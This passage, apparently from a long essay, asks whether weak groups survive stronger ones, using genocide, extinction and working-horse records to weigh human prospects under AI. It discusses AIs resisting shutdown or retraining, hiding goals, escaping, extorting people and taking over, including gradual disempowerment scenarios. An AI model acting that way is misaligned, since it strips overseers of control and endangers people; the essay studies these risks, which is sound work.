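In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, political scientist Barbara Harff (2003) gives a rate, though for a different question. She studied 126 internal wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or politicide (the mass murder of political opponents) began during 35 of them, or 28%.

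Harff's 28% is the risk of mass murder once a country is already in violent upheaval. The risk for a powerless group in a peaceful country is presumably much lower. Harff also counted episodes, not groups, and many of the groups that suffered genocide or politicide survived as groups. Her figure therefore doesn't measure the chance that a group without power will be destroyed.

### Powerless groups that survived

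Many groups have lacked power for a long time without being destroyed, and women are the largest. For most of recorded history, men made the laws and commanded the armies almost everywhere. No country let women vote in national elections until New Zealand did in 1893, and Switzerland did not until 1971. The law often let husbands beat their wives or take their property, but women as a group were never at risk of extinction. Men could not have destroyed them without ending their own societies, so this case provides little evidence about groups that a stronger party could do without.

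Small states are a better comparison. Neither Liechtenstein nor Luxembourg could have defeated a large neighbour at any point in the last century, but both still exist. Liechtenstein abolished its army in 1868. Germany occupied Luxembourg in both world wars, yet Luxembourg is now one of the richest countries in the world.

Black South Africans had no vote in national elections until 1994, and the apartheid state forced millions of them from their homes. They fit EPR's "discriminated" category well. They nevertheless remained a large and growing majority, and the economy depended on their labour. Many castes and minorities elsewhere have also survived centuries of oppression, though often in misery.

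But a long record of survival does not guarantee safety. Jews lived in Europe for about two thousand years with little political power. Rulers taxed them, expelled them and sometimes allowed mobs to massacre them, but Jewish communities persisted. Then Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews, roughly two-thirds of those in Europe, within a few years. An observer in 1900 who estimated the danger from the average of earlier centuries would have badly underestimated it. The danger grew mainly because different people held power and wanted different things. Jews elsewhere survived because the Nazis could not reach them.

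### Other species

In his second species argument, Ngo treats the fate of other animals as a warning to humans. The record supports this warning much more strongly for some kinds of animal than for others.

Large mammals did especially badly. In *Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents*, Anthony Barnosky and colleagues (2004) counted the losses among mammals heavier than about 44 kilograms over roughly the last 50,000 years. Australia lost 88% of its genera (groups of closely related species), South America 83% and North America 72%, while Eurasia lost only about a third and Africa about a fifth. Researchers still disagree about how much of this climate change caused, but the heaviest losses were on the continents that humans reached last.

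More recent extinctions account for a smaller share of species. The *Global Assessment Report* (2019) of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) estimates that humans have driven at least 680 vertebrate species to extinction since 1500, around 1% of the vertebrates known to science. But it also estimates that about a million animal and plant species now face extinction, many of them within decades.

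The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, the standard record of species at risk. Its October 2025 update listed 48,646 species as threatened, or 28% of the 172,620 assessed. That 28% is not the chance that a typical species will die out this century, because the assessed species are not a random sample of all life and "threatened" covers everything from a species in steady decline to one with a few dozen members left.

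Gorillas are the usual example in arguments about AI. The IUCN classes every species of gorilla, chimpanzee, bonobo and orangutan as endangered or critically endangered. People hunt them and clear their forests, mostly for farms, timber and mines, and very few do so out of hostility to apes. Mountain gorillas are a partial exception, having recovered to just over 1,000 after decades of protection.

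Some species have become abundant because they are useful to humans. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimate in *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023) that the world's livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes, humans about 390 million, and all wild land mammals together only about 20 million. The last known aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died in Poland in 1627, but its domesticated descendants now number well over a billion.

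Cattle, pigs and chickens are among the most successful animals on Earth by number, but many of them live badly. *Leg disorders in broiler chickens* (Toby Knowles and colleagues, 2008) examined British flocks of chickens bred for meat. At about 40 days old, more than a quarter of the birds walked poorly and about 3% could hardly walk. Farmers usually kill chickens bred for meat at around six weeks. A less powerful group can thus survive for as long as the stronger party wants what it provides, while its members still have very bad lives.

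A species can also stop being useful to the people who keep it, as England's working horses did. The economic historian Gregory Clark writes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that their number kept rising through the Industrial Revolution, because railways and factories created more short-distance hauling, and peaked at 3.25 million in 1901. Then engines replaced them, and by 1924 fewer than two million were left. Clark notes that the horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage no longer covered the cost of their feed. In the United States, the number of horses and mules fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

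The horse population fell without any conflict, as owners bred fewer horses and sent many to slaughter. The species survived because people still enjoyed riding and racing horses. By 1900, new machines had been making horses more valuable for a century, so anyone who judged their prospects then from past experience would have been far too optimistic.

Unlike human workers, horses owned nothing and did not decide whether to breed, which weakens the comparison. People who lost their jobs to machines might still live on savings, rents or public benefits. But these would protect them only if whoever held power kept respecting their property and paying the benefits.

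### Gaps in the evidence

These cases are a poor sample of what happens to weaker groups. A people that vanished before anyone described it may be missing from the records, even by name, and Hamilton and colleagues could only take a census of societies that still existed. Studies of survivors therefore make contact look less deadly than it was and recovery look more common than it was.

Famous disasters distort the picture in the opposite direction. Writers who want to illustrate the dangers of powerlessness choose the Aztecs or the gorillas, and seldom mention weak groups that have survived, such as the people of Liechtenstein. Research on genocide has had a similar problem. *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (2020) reports that critics faulted earlier datasets for omitting attempted genocides that failed or were prevented. Researchers who look only at completed genocides cannot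 tell how often groups in the same position escape.

The 75% figure is also closer to one large observation than to hundreds of separate ones, because the Brazilian societies faced the same few empires, the same diseases and, later, the same industries. If those empires had been unusually brutal, or the diseases unusually deadly, most of the societies would have suffered together.

Dangers from AI might be smaller than these cases suggest. The main cause of death in the Americas was disease that the newcomers spread unintentionally, and AI systems would carry no germs. There are also more than eight billion humans, spread over nearly all the world's land, while the median Brazilian society had 245 members at contact. Finally, humans build AI systems and can try to shape their goals, whereas no Amazonian people had any say in what the Portuguese were like.

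Other differences make AI look worse than human conquerors. Human conquerors needed air, water and farmland, so they had no reason to make the land uninhabitable for people in general. They could have children with the conquered, and some conquerors came to side with them. Survivors could learn the conquerors' language, work for wages and eventually vote. People might have none of these protections against AI systems.

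### What the destroyed groups had in common

Nearly all of these groups lacked control over their world, so lack of control cannot explain why some disappeared and others survived. Several other features seem to be associated with destruction, although the evidence is much better for some than for others.

Less powerful groups fare worse when a stronger one arrives suddenly, because they have no time to adapt. American peoples had no immunity to European diseases, and epidemics in the Amazon killed a smaller share of people as the time since contact grew. The pattern among large mammals looks similar. Those in Africa had lived alongside humans and their ancestors the longest, and they lost the fewest genera. The mechanisms differ, since human survivors acquired immunity while African mammals may have evolved to avoid hunters.

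Small groups are also much easier to destroy. Hamilton and colleagues simulated populations of different sizes over the century after contact. Populations of two died out in 98% of the simulations, while those of more than 500 almost never did. Changes in death and birth rates mattered most for groups of about 15 people, since smaller groups often died out through bad luck whatever the rates were. The simulations ignored inbreeding, which would make the smallest groups even more likely to die out. Humanity is far too large to die out through bad luck like this, but its size would protect it much less against something that affected everyone at once.

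Competition for land can endanger a weaker group when the stronger party can use the land without the people or animals living there. Miners in the Amazon do not need the people whose rivers they pollute. Farmers wanted the aurochs' pastures for their own cattle. But in apartheid South Africa, white farmers and mine owners wanted black workers as well as the land, so they had a reason to keep the workers alive.

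For killing by governments, Harff's comparison is the most informative because it includes cases where the killing did not happen. Six factors allowed her to tell the 35 upheavals that led to genocide or politicide from the 91 that did not with 74% accuracy:

- the scale of the upheaval
- an earlier genocide in the same country
- a ruling elite with an ideology that excluded some people from moral concern or full citizenship
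- autocratic government
- an elite drawn mainly from an ethnic minority
- little trade with other countries

Most of these factors describe the rulers and their circumstances, not the weakness of the victims. An accuracy of 74% is useful for deciding which countries to watch, but it means that about a quarter of the cases are misclassified.

The last feature is how few consequences the stronger party faces for doing harm. PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* reports critics' view that governments neglect these peoples because they do not vote and other people want their land. *Military capacity and state-perpetrated killings during internal conflicts* uses data on 60 governments and 195 rebel groups from 1990 to 2011 to test whether a stronger army helps a government defeat rebels without attacking civilians or makes attacking civilians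 easier. It finds that governments with greater military capacity killed more civilians where doing so had few political consequences, namely in autocracies and when the victims belonged to ethnic groups other than the government's own.

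## What can protect a group that lacks control

If governments kill more civilians when they have little to lose by it, a weak group's safety depends partly on what the strong would lose by harming it. Even a group with no weapons can have some protection. The strong may need the same laws that protect the weak, or earn more by trading with the weak than by robbing them. They may also leave the weak alone because they already have all they want, or because they care slightly about the weak and would give up almost nothing by sparing them.

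### Law that the strong need for themselves

Few pensioners could defend their savings by force, but they seldom have to, because the workers around them rely on the same property law. Hanson applies this idea to robots in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a blog post about what kind of robots people should want. He asks readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire in. They would look for people they liked, low prices and protection from thieves, and would care much less how the locals answered surveys about their values. Humans among far more capable robots would be in a similar position, with few skills to sell but some property to live on. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), Hanson predicts that almost all pay for work will eventually go to robots or their owners. He thinks the robots' economy would be so rich that even a modest human income from property would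 buy a comfortable life.

Whether law protects humans depends on the robots using the same law among themselves as they use with humans. If they do, a robot that robs a human weakens the rule that protects its own property. But Hanson's 2009 post states this as a condition and gives no reason to expect it. One reader objected that the law would also have to stop any machine from seizing all power, since a sole ruler would have no equals to keep the peace with.

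Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2025), tries to supply the missing reason. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He proposes that AI systems with lasting goals should be free to earn wages, own property and make contracts, so that they would have something to lose if property became insecure. His main example is Alaska, where private and state wealth is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to take it all, and they would win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because everybody else would fear that their own property would be taken next, and people who expect to lose what they make stop working and investing.

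He also points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized most land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, though there was also a civil war, so the seizures caused only part of these declines. The Bolsheviks also threatened nearly everyone's property, which makes Russia a poor guide to what happens when rulers rob only one group.

On Assadi's account, AIs would not have to like humans or need their labour. Humans could live entirely on rents and dividends, and AIs would still respect their property because everyone expected everyone else to. He names three circumstances in which AIs might settle on a different rule:

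- a single AI outgrows the rest of the world
- some AIs become so good at acting together that they no longer need property law to do it
- AIs agree to respect one another's property and nobody else's

He gives a 5–10% chance to a software "intelligence explosion", the very fast self-improvement that might produce the single dominant AI. Otherwise, he expects many kinds of AI to develop gradually inside human institutions and come to depend on those institutions.

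### Who would be next?

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), host Daniel Filan presses Assadi on whether AIs could leave humans out. Filan notes that a Californian can easily imagine being in an Alaskan's place. But AIs that did all the useful work might see an obvious line between themselves and humans who produced nothing. They could take everything the humans owned without alarming any AI that still had a job.

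Assadi replies that AIs will become obsolete too. He imagines a world with weak, medium and strong AIs. Once humans have lost everything, the weak AIs are the weakest group left, and newer models will eventually do their work too. A weak AI that hopes to live on its savings therefore has good reason to oppose a rule that lets the strong rob those who are no longer useful.

Filan then imagines AIs that can never become obsolete and make up 60% of the workforce. Assadi thinks they would still worry about the other 40%, who might strike or demand higher pay if they felt threatened. But Filan notes the top AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Human conquerors can't do anything like that, so conquest might tempt AIs more. Assadi says the weaker AIs could wreck their own computers first. Neither has much evidence about how that contest would go.

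Filan's example of pigs is harder to answer. By Assadi's reasoning, people should spare pigs today for fear that AIs will one day treat people as people treated pigs, but very few do. Assadi replies that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. Assadi also points out that animals don't keep to any rule against killing. Even so, an AI that spared humans to set an example would benefit only if its successors chose to follow that example, and it couldn't force them to.

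The strong have also sometimes kept the law's protection for themselves and denied it to the weak. Assadi discusses the Cherokees, who adopted modern farming and a government modelled on that of the United States, as Thomas Jefferson's policy encouraged. Andrew Jackson's administration then broke the country's treaties with them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but later that year the state raffled the land off to white citizens. In 1838 soldiers drove out most of the remaining Cherokees, and thousands died.

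Assadi considers taking the Cherokee's land a blunder even by the Americans' own standards, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American promises. That may be right, but property rights among white Georgians did not collapse. Those who won Cherokee land in the lottery could farm, sell or mortgage it like any other land. White Georgians did not expect to become Cherokee, so they had no reason to fear that their own land would be taken next. Workers, by contrast, expect to grow old, which is one reason they leave retirees' pensions alone. Whether humans could rely on property law among AIs would therefore depend on how many of the AIs expected to end up in a position like the humans'.

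A law that benefits AIs as a whole may also fail because a few AIs break it. Filan suggests that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of trying to take human property, and that once one had succeeded, the others would have less reason to hold back. As with Caplan's emulated humans, many small chances can add up to a large one. Assadi finds this somewhat worrying but thinks AIs might police one another to protect the system.

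Another difficulty is that companies might not pay to build AIs that kept their own wages. Assadi suggests that companies could train AIs to hand over most of the money, or that the law could entitle companies to a share of the AIs' earnings. Filan replies that if companies can train AIs to give away their wages, they can probably train them to leave humans alone, and then humans hardly need property law to protect them. Assadi agrees that the proposal would be pointless if such training worked forever, but he expects the values of later AIs to drift and wants the legal system in place before they do. He estimates a 5–10% risk of human extinction or enslavement with AI property rights, and perhaps twice that without them.

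### Trade, and workers who cost more than they earn

A stronger party may want to keep a weaker group alive for its labour, even if the stronger party does every job better. The weaker group needs only a comparative advantage, meaning it gives up less of other goods to produce some particular good than the stronger party does.

Suppose an AI system can make 100 designs or carry out 10 repairs in a day, while a human can make one design or carry out one repair. The AI is far better at both tasks, but it gives up 10 designs for each repair it does, while the human gives up only one. If the AI gives the human 4 designs in exchange for a repair, the human ends the day with 4 designs instead of 1, and the AI has 6 more designs than if it had done the repair itself.

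In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein expect that humans may still be able to sell their labour long after AIs surpass them at every task, because AI labour could become so valuable that AIs would rather leave less valuable jobs to people.

However, the theory doesn't guarantee a wage that anyone can live on. The AI in the example will never pay more than 10 designs for a repair, because it could do the repair itself at that price. Suppose the land and energy that keep a human alive for a day could instead run AI systems long enough to make 12 designs. The human would then earn at most 10 designs a day, which is less than the same land and energy could produce by running AI systems.

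Faster AIs make the problem worse. If the AI doubles its speed at both tasks without using more energy, it still gives up 10 designs to make one repair, so the highest possible wage stays the same. But the land and energy the human needs to survive could now yield 24 designs. The human still has a comparative advantage in repairs, yet can afford less than half of that land and energy.

Trade stopped protecting England's horses once their work no longer paid for their feed. Yudkowsky mentions horses in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) and adds a human example. He writes that European settlers could have traded with Native Americans, but that the settlers did not necessarily value Native Americans' labor more than their land. People who own land can live on the rent even if nobody wants to hire them, but then their safety again depends on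 property law, and trade adds little to it.

Grace's *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023) disputes a popular reason for doubting that AIs would trade with humans at all, which is that people don't trade with ants because ants are too weak and stupid to offer anything. Grace thinks the obstacle is communication. Ants could clean the insides of pipes or chase other insects off crops if people could explain the job and reach an agreement with them. Humans and AIs can talk to each other, so they would not face this obstacle.

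Filan suspects that AIs might cooperate in ways that humans cannot follow, so explaining a useful task to a person could be more trouble than it was worth. Assadi answers that a man selling ice cream on a beach doesn't understand how Amazon organises its warehouses, yet Amazon doesn't take his stock. People can take part in the kinds of trade they do understand.

Grace's argument addresses one barrier to trade, the inability to communicate, but not the resources a group needs to survive. An ant colony feeds itself, so almost any job it did would be worth a little sugar. Humans need farmland, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures, and being able to talk doesn't reduce those needs.

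### Salib and Goldstein's game

Trade might keep the peace even between parties that distrust each other. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib says that how AIs treat humans will depend significantly on how humans treat them. AI systems are currently property, so the law lets a company replace an AI that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%, and the company would gain by doing so. An AI that wants to pursue its own goals therefore has a reason to resist, and governments would probably help the company overcome that resistance.

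Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can "attack" the other. Humans attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. AIs attack by permanently stopping humans from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
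| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans do better by attacking, whatever the AIs do. They get a payoff of 1,000 instead of 0 if the AIs attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the AIs don't. The AIs face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening the AIs with punishment makes no difference, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

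A law against deleting or retraining AIs might bring peace, but the peace would be fragile. In one version, humans still exploit the AIs but treat them less badly, so that humans get 3,500 and AIs get 1,500. The AIs obey because they would get less from a war. But suppose that a successful attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, because fighting causes greater losses. The AIs need more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting AIs to leaving them alone. A total of 3,999 is too small to give both sides what they need. The AIs would also doubt that humans would keep a promise that requires them to give up so much, which is another case of the commitment problem.

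Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. They use a much smaller game between a buyer and a seller to show what a contract does.

| What happens | Without an enforceable contract | With one |
|---|---|---|
| No payment, no delivery | 1 each | 1 each |
| Delivery, but no payment | Buyer 5, seller 0 | 2 each |
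| Payment, but no delivery | Buyer 0, seller 5 | 2 each |
| Payment and delivery | 3 each | 3 each |

Two sides won't trade if each does best by cheating. A contract removes the incentive to cheat by letting the injured party go to court.

A contract not to start a war would be useless, because the victor would face no court. But courts can enforce a contract to swap computing time for a new vaccine, and the two sides can make such deals for as long as they both survive. Each completed trade leaves each side 2 units better off than without it. If peace is worth 3,000 units plus the gains from trade, then peace with more than 1,000 trades is worth more than the 5,000 units from a surprise attack.

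In this simple calculation, attacking is still the best response to an attack, because it yields 1,000 rather than 0 and nobody trades during a war. The rights make peace stable only if both sides expect it. If AIs needed humans less and gained only 0.02 from each trade, it would take more than 100,000 trades to outweigh the gain from attacking. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of roughly human ability, with a wide margin on either side, and accept that much stronger systems might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them.

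### Crimes that pay

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett builds on their proposal. He expects the first AI agents with their own goals to be too weak to take over the world. While people can modify them or shut them down at will, these agents have a reason to hide their goals or escape. If they could own property, they could pursue their goals openly. Barnett's example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it stole them, it would risk being imprisoned or deactivated, and it would get no paperclips during that time. It would do better to earn money and buy them. Barnett would combine these freedoms with some controls on AIs.

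A commenter compares this to ending burglary by giving burglars the money. The commenter argues that AIs will look for ways around any rule that keeps them from something they want, however much the rules already allow. The paperclip AI gets more paperclips if it can own property, but it might get even more if it could also start a pandemic, since AIs don't fall ill. A pandemic would damage the economy the AI trades in, but only if humans still do useful work.

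Barnett replies that people also want different things and mostly live in peace. He cites Fearon's argument that rational parties can normally find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. The commenter answers that the bargain here would be extortion. The AI could demand money for not releasing the disease, and it or another AI could demand more five minutes later. The commenter also thinks that human peace depends a great deal on people's strong desire to fit in, which AIs may not share.

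In the commenter's example, an AI could double its wealth by killing the humans who were mismanaging a joint business, and the authorities would have a 40% chance of catching it. Even if it lost everything when caught, its expected wealth would be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it has now. The authorities would need to catch such an AI at least half the time to deter it. Property rights help by giving AIs more to lose, but only if somebody can detect and punish their crimes. A less powerful group could not do that without help from other AIs.

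### A strong party that has enough

Sometimes a weak group survives because the strong don't want everything. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007), the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein model a world without law or trade. There is a fixed stock of goods, and everyone is strictly ranked by strength. Anyone can take anything from anyone weaker without losing anything, but each agent can consume only a limited amount. The jungle is in equilibrium when nobody can do better by taking unclaimed goods or robbing somebody weaker. One such equilibrium results when the strongest agent chooses what it likes best, the next strongest chooses from what remains, and so on.

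Suppose that a strong group and a weak group share 10 units of land. If the strong group wants 7 units, the weak group keeps 3. If the strong group wants 10 or more, the weak group keeps nothing. In general, if the stronger groups together want W units, the weak group keeps

10 − W, or nothing if W is 10 or more

The weak group can keep its 3 units without having rights or skills, and without anyone caring about it. But the total W can grow even if each group's wants are modest. Three strong groups that want 3 units each leave 1 unit, and a fourth would leave none. Each group's wants may also rise. A group that wants 7 units today and 5% more each year will want all 10 within eight years.

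Three units may also be too few to live on, or the wrong ones. If the strong group takes the only river, the weak group's dry land may be useless. A strong group that wants only 7 units might also take the rest as insurance against a drought or a rival.

Piccione and Rubinstein show that the jungle can be efficient in the economist's sense, meaning that no change would help one agent without hurting another. This can be true even if the weakest agent starves. Their model exaggerates the danger in one respect, because real theft takes effort. A strong group that would gain very little from the last 3 units may not bother to take them, even if the weak group could barely fight back.

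### The price of sparing humanity

A strong party that wants everything might still leave the weak enough to live on if it cared about them slightly. For AI systems that spread through space, the cost could be tiny. The Earth has a radius of about 6,371 km and is about 149.6 million km from the Sun, so the share of sunlight that reaches it is

6,371² / (4 × 149,600,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI civilisation that captured all the rest of the Sun's light would hardly notice the loss.

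Yudkowsky accepts the figure but doesn't find it reassuring. Bernard Arnault, the French businessman, had about $170 billion at the time, and the same share of his fortune would be about $77. Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it, and Yudkowsky sees no reason for an AI to give up sunlight just because it has plenty. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that this refutes only the idea that AIs would spare humans as part of a trade, and that they might still spare them for some other reason, such as concern for humans.

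Paul Christiano, a researcher who has worked on training AI systems from human feedback, argued that even slight concern for humans could protect them in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Humans often give some weight to what weaker beings want, and Christiano thinks AIs could easily end up doing the same. If an AI valued human survival at only a billionth of everything it could get, it would still be willing to give up more than twice what it would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Christiano estimates a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance of a takeover that kills most humans, so he expects most people to survive in about half of takeovers.

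Soares and Yudkowsky mainly dispute what the AI would care about. Wanting existing humans to live as they please is a very specific wish. An AI might have a similar drive that something other than living humans would satisfy better, just as artificial sweeteners satisfy a taste that evolved for ripe fruit. If so, a stronger drive wouldn't protect humans. An AI could also care enough to keep a few humans alive, but in conditions they would hate.

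Human behaviour offers some evidence for both sides. Conservationists who cared about mountain gorillas brought them back from near extinction, but Salib and Goldstein note that consumers refuse to pay even slightly more to prevent enormous suffering on farms. However, "slightly more" is a far larger share of a shopper's income than the Earth's share of sunlight, which is one part in 2.2 billion. For someone who earns $50,000 a year, that share would be about two thousandths of a cent, and nobody knows how many shoppers would refuse to pay that.

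The sunlight figure also leaves out some of what an AI would give up by sparing humans. An AI that had just taken power would probably still be on Earth, where it could use the same land, metals and power stations that humans need. Assadi calls it silly to worry that AIs will want the atoms in human bodies, since people own far more matter than their bodies contain. Filan replies that people need some of that other matter to stay alive. To spare humans, the AI might have to build more slowly, or move heavy industry into space before its waste heat made the Earth too hot.

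A patient AI might lose little even from this delay. Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that the part of the universe humanity could ever reach shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, so a two-year delay would lose the AI about as much as giving up the sunlight. But an AI racing against a rival might lose everything in those two years, and an AI that feared a human-built competitor would have to spend resources on guards as well as give up the sunlight.

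### Rivals as protectors

Rivalry between strong powers can give a weak group allies. Suppose one power has a strength of 50, its rival has 45, and a weak group has 10. The weak group could not defeat either power alone, but with its help the rival would have 55 and could win. Both powers then have a reason to treat it well. If the weak group had a strength of only 1, its help would make no difference, and neither power would need to offer it anything.

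The city-state of Tlaxcala was in the stronger of these positions when the Spanish reached Mexico. It joined them against the Aztecs and afterwards kept some of its land, though the alliance did nothing to stop European diseases. Native peoples around the Great Lakes also gained from rivalry for decades by playing the British and the French against each other. After Britain conquered French Canada in 1760, the British commander cut back the gifts that had helped keep the peace.

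Assadi doubts that all AIs would side together against all humans. Mixed coalitions seem just as natural to him, as long as AIs have rights. If they don't, he fears something like past slave revolts. In 1804, after Haiti's former slaves had won independence, their leader Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the remaining French.

Rivalry can also hurt people whom neither side wants to harm. Germany had no quarrel with Belgium in 1914, but invaded it because that was the quickest way to attack France. Rival AIs might similarly harm humans while fighting over the Earth's power stations, and even an AI that sided with humans could ruin the climate or the food supply while trying to win. Humans would therefore be safer if their allies could deter a war instead of having to fight it.

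Allies may also stop being useful to each other when a rivalry ends. If one AI, or one closely united group of AIs, defeated the others, it would no longer need laws to keep peace with equals, and no rival would be seeking human support. Unless humans still had something the winner wanted to trade for, their survival would depend on how much it wanted for itself and whether it cared about them.

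## When AI systems come to dominate gradually

AI systems could come to dominate the world without defeating humans in a conflict. A company might let an AI system do its purchasing because the system is cheaper, and a ministry might use one for tax inspections for the same reason. A lonely man might talk to one every evening because it is patient with him. None of them intends to give up human control over the future. But if enough people make choices like these, human decisions could come to matter very little, and humans would become the less powerful group.

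Kulveit and colleagues named this process gradual disempowerment in January 2025. They think it could end in catastrophe even if AI systems never act together to seize power.

### How people would lose influence

The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well, for two reasons. People steer these institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The institutions also need people to work, fight and pay taxes, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy and content. This second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on its people in this way. AI could weaken both people's influence over these institutions and the institutions' need for people.

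In the United States, pay for labour is about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending is about 70%. The economy therefore consists mostly of people making things for one another. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved on to harder ones. If AI systems did nearly all mental work better than people, people might have no harder tasks to move to.

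Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep people in charge to lose business to firms that don't. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and follow safety rules for workers, but not for software. People may stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which would leave employers even more dependent on machines. As wages shrank, less of the economy would respond to what ordinary people want to buy.

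Governments have depended on people too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed their citizens' taxes, labour and military service. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse to shoot protesters. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would have much less to fear from its citizens. It might also be able to predict a protest and break it up before it grew.

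When ideas spread only through people, the harm they do to those people limits how far they spread. A sect that tells its members to kill themselves, for example, loses the people who could recruit others. If AI systems also produced beliefs and passed them on, an idea that was fatal to humans could keep spreading after its human followers had died. New ideas might also appear faster than people could learn which ones were dangerous.

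A failing institution can influence the healthy one that might have corrected it. A state can restrain companies, for example, but companies can also sway the state, as the tobacco industry did when it spent decades using its profits to influence governments and public opinion. Solving a problem in one part of society can also create one in another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People recover some of their income and can afford food without working, but they lose political power because the government no longer needs their taxes, while they need its payments.

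### From lost influence to lasting harm

So far the argument covers how humans might lose control, but not why they would suffer lasting harm. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America today, which produce more elaborate art than ever and have stronger ties with one another, but remain marginal in the states around them. That position is bad in some ways, but it is not destruction, so the argument is incomplete without a reason why humans would go from relative to absolute disempowerment.

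One possible reason is scarcity, as David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, explained in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He expects the first phase to look very good for the average person, because almost everything gets cheaper, and he thinks it might last a long time. The frightening phase would come after the economy had doubled so often that land or energy ran short. He imagines a family living in luxury on one acre, which the rest of society comes to see as "criminally decadent" because the same resources could run perhaps millions of virtual beings.

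Growth could therefore make people richer and still leave them unable to eat. Suppose, with invented figures, that a family spends 5% of its income on the use of the land that feeds it. Its income grows by 5% a year, but the machine economy bids up the rent on land by 30% a year. After n years, the share of its income that goes on land is

0.05 × (1.30 / 1.05)^n

which reaches 100% after about 14 years. By then the family could afford nearly twice as many films or gadgets as at the start, but only if it stopped eating. A family that owned its land outright would escape this, though only for as long as others respected its title.

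People might also lose the protection that came from being needed. The best available evidence on this is from countries that depend on oil revenue. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where the state has used oil money to provide citizens with free healthcare and many government jobs. The evidence from oil states supports the claim that governments which don't need taxpayers tend to give them little say, but it doesn't show that such governments let their people starve. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive a windfall if people build them first.

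The rulers of oil states are also human, and they rely on human soldiers and officials. An economy run by AI systems for other AI systems might lack even these ties to people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that such an economy might stop maintaining the supply chains that people need, because human customers would account for so little of its business.

Gradual disempowerment mainly supports the premise about restraint in the inference from powerlessness to danger, since it removes several things that have held the strong back. It gives less support to the premise that the stronger party will threaten something humans need, which depends on a forecast of scarcity in the distant future. Duvenaud grants that humans might keep collecting some small rent forever, and calls this one of the fuzzier parts of his account.

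Two older scenarios also begin slowly but can end suddenly. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) has two parts. In the first, AI systems become very good at whatever people can measure, so police forces reduce reported crimes instead of crime, and investors grow richer on paper while losing control over resources. In the second, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake and behave well until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once, perhaps during a war. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption, wear down society's ability to cope until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse. The scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues requires neither a final shock nor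 AI systems that seek power, so it is harder to rule out, though it is also harder to picture.

### Owners who stay rich

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could concentrate power, doubts that all humans would lose power, even if people no longer earned wages. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, he expects a small number of humans to hold enormous power. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, competition between easily copied workers may push their pay down to what it costs to run them. Governments could also tax those wages heavily and give the money to people. An owner who stops supervising her AI systems because of competition still has no obvious reason to give them her money.

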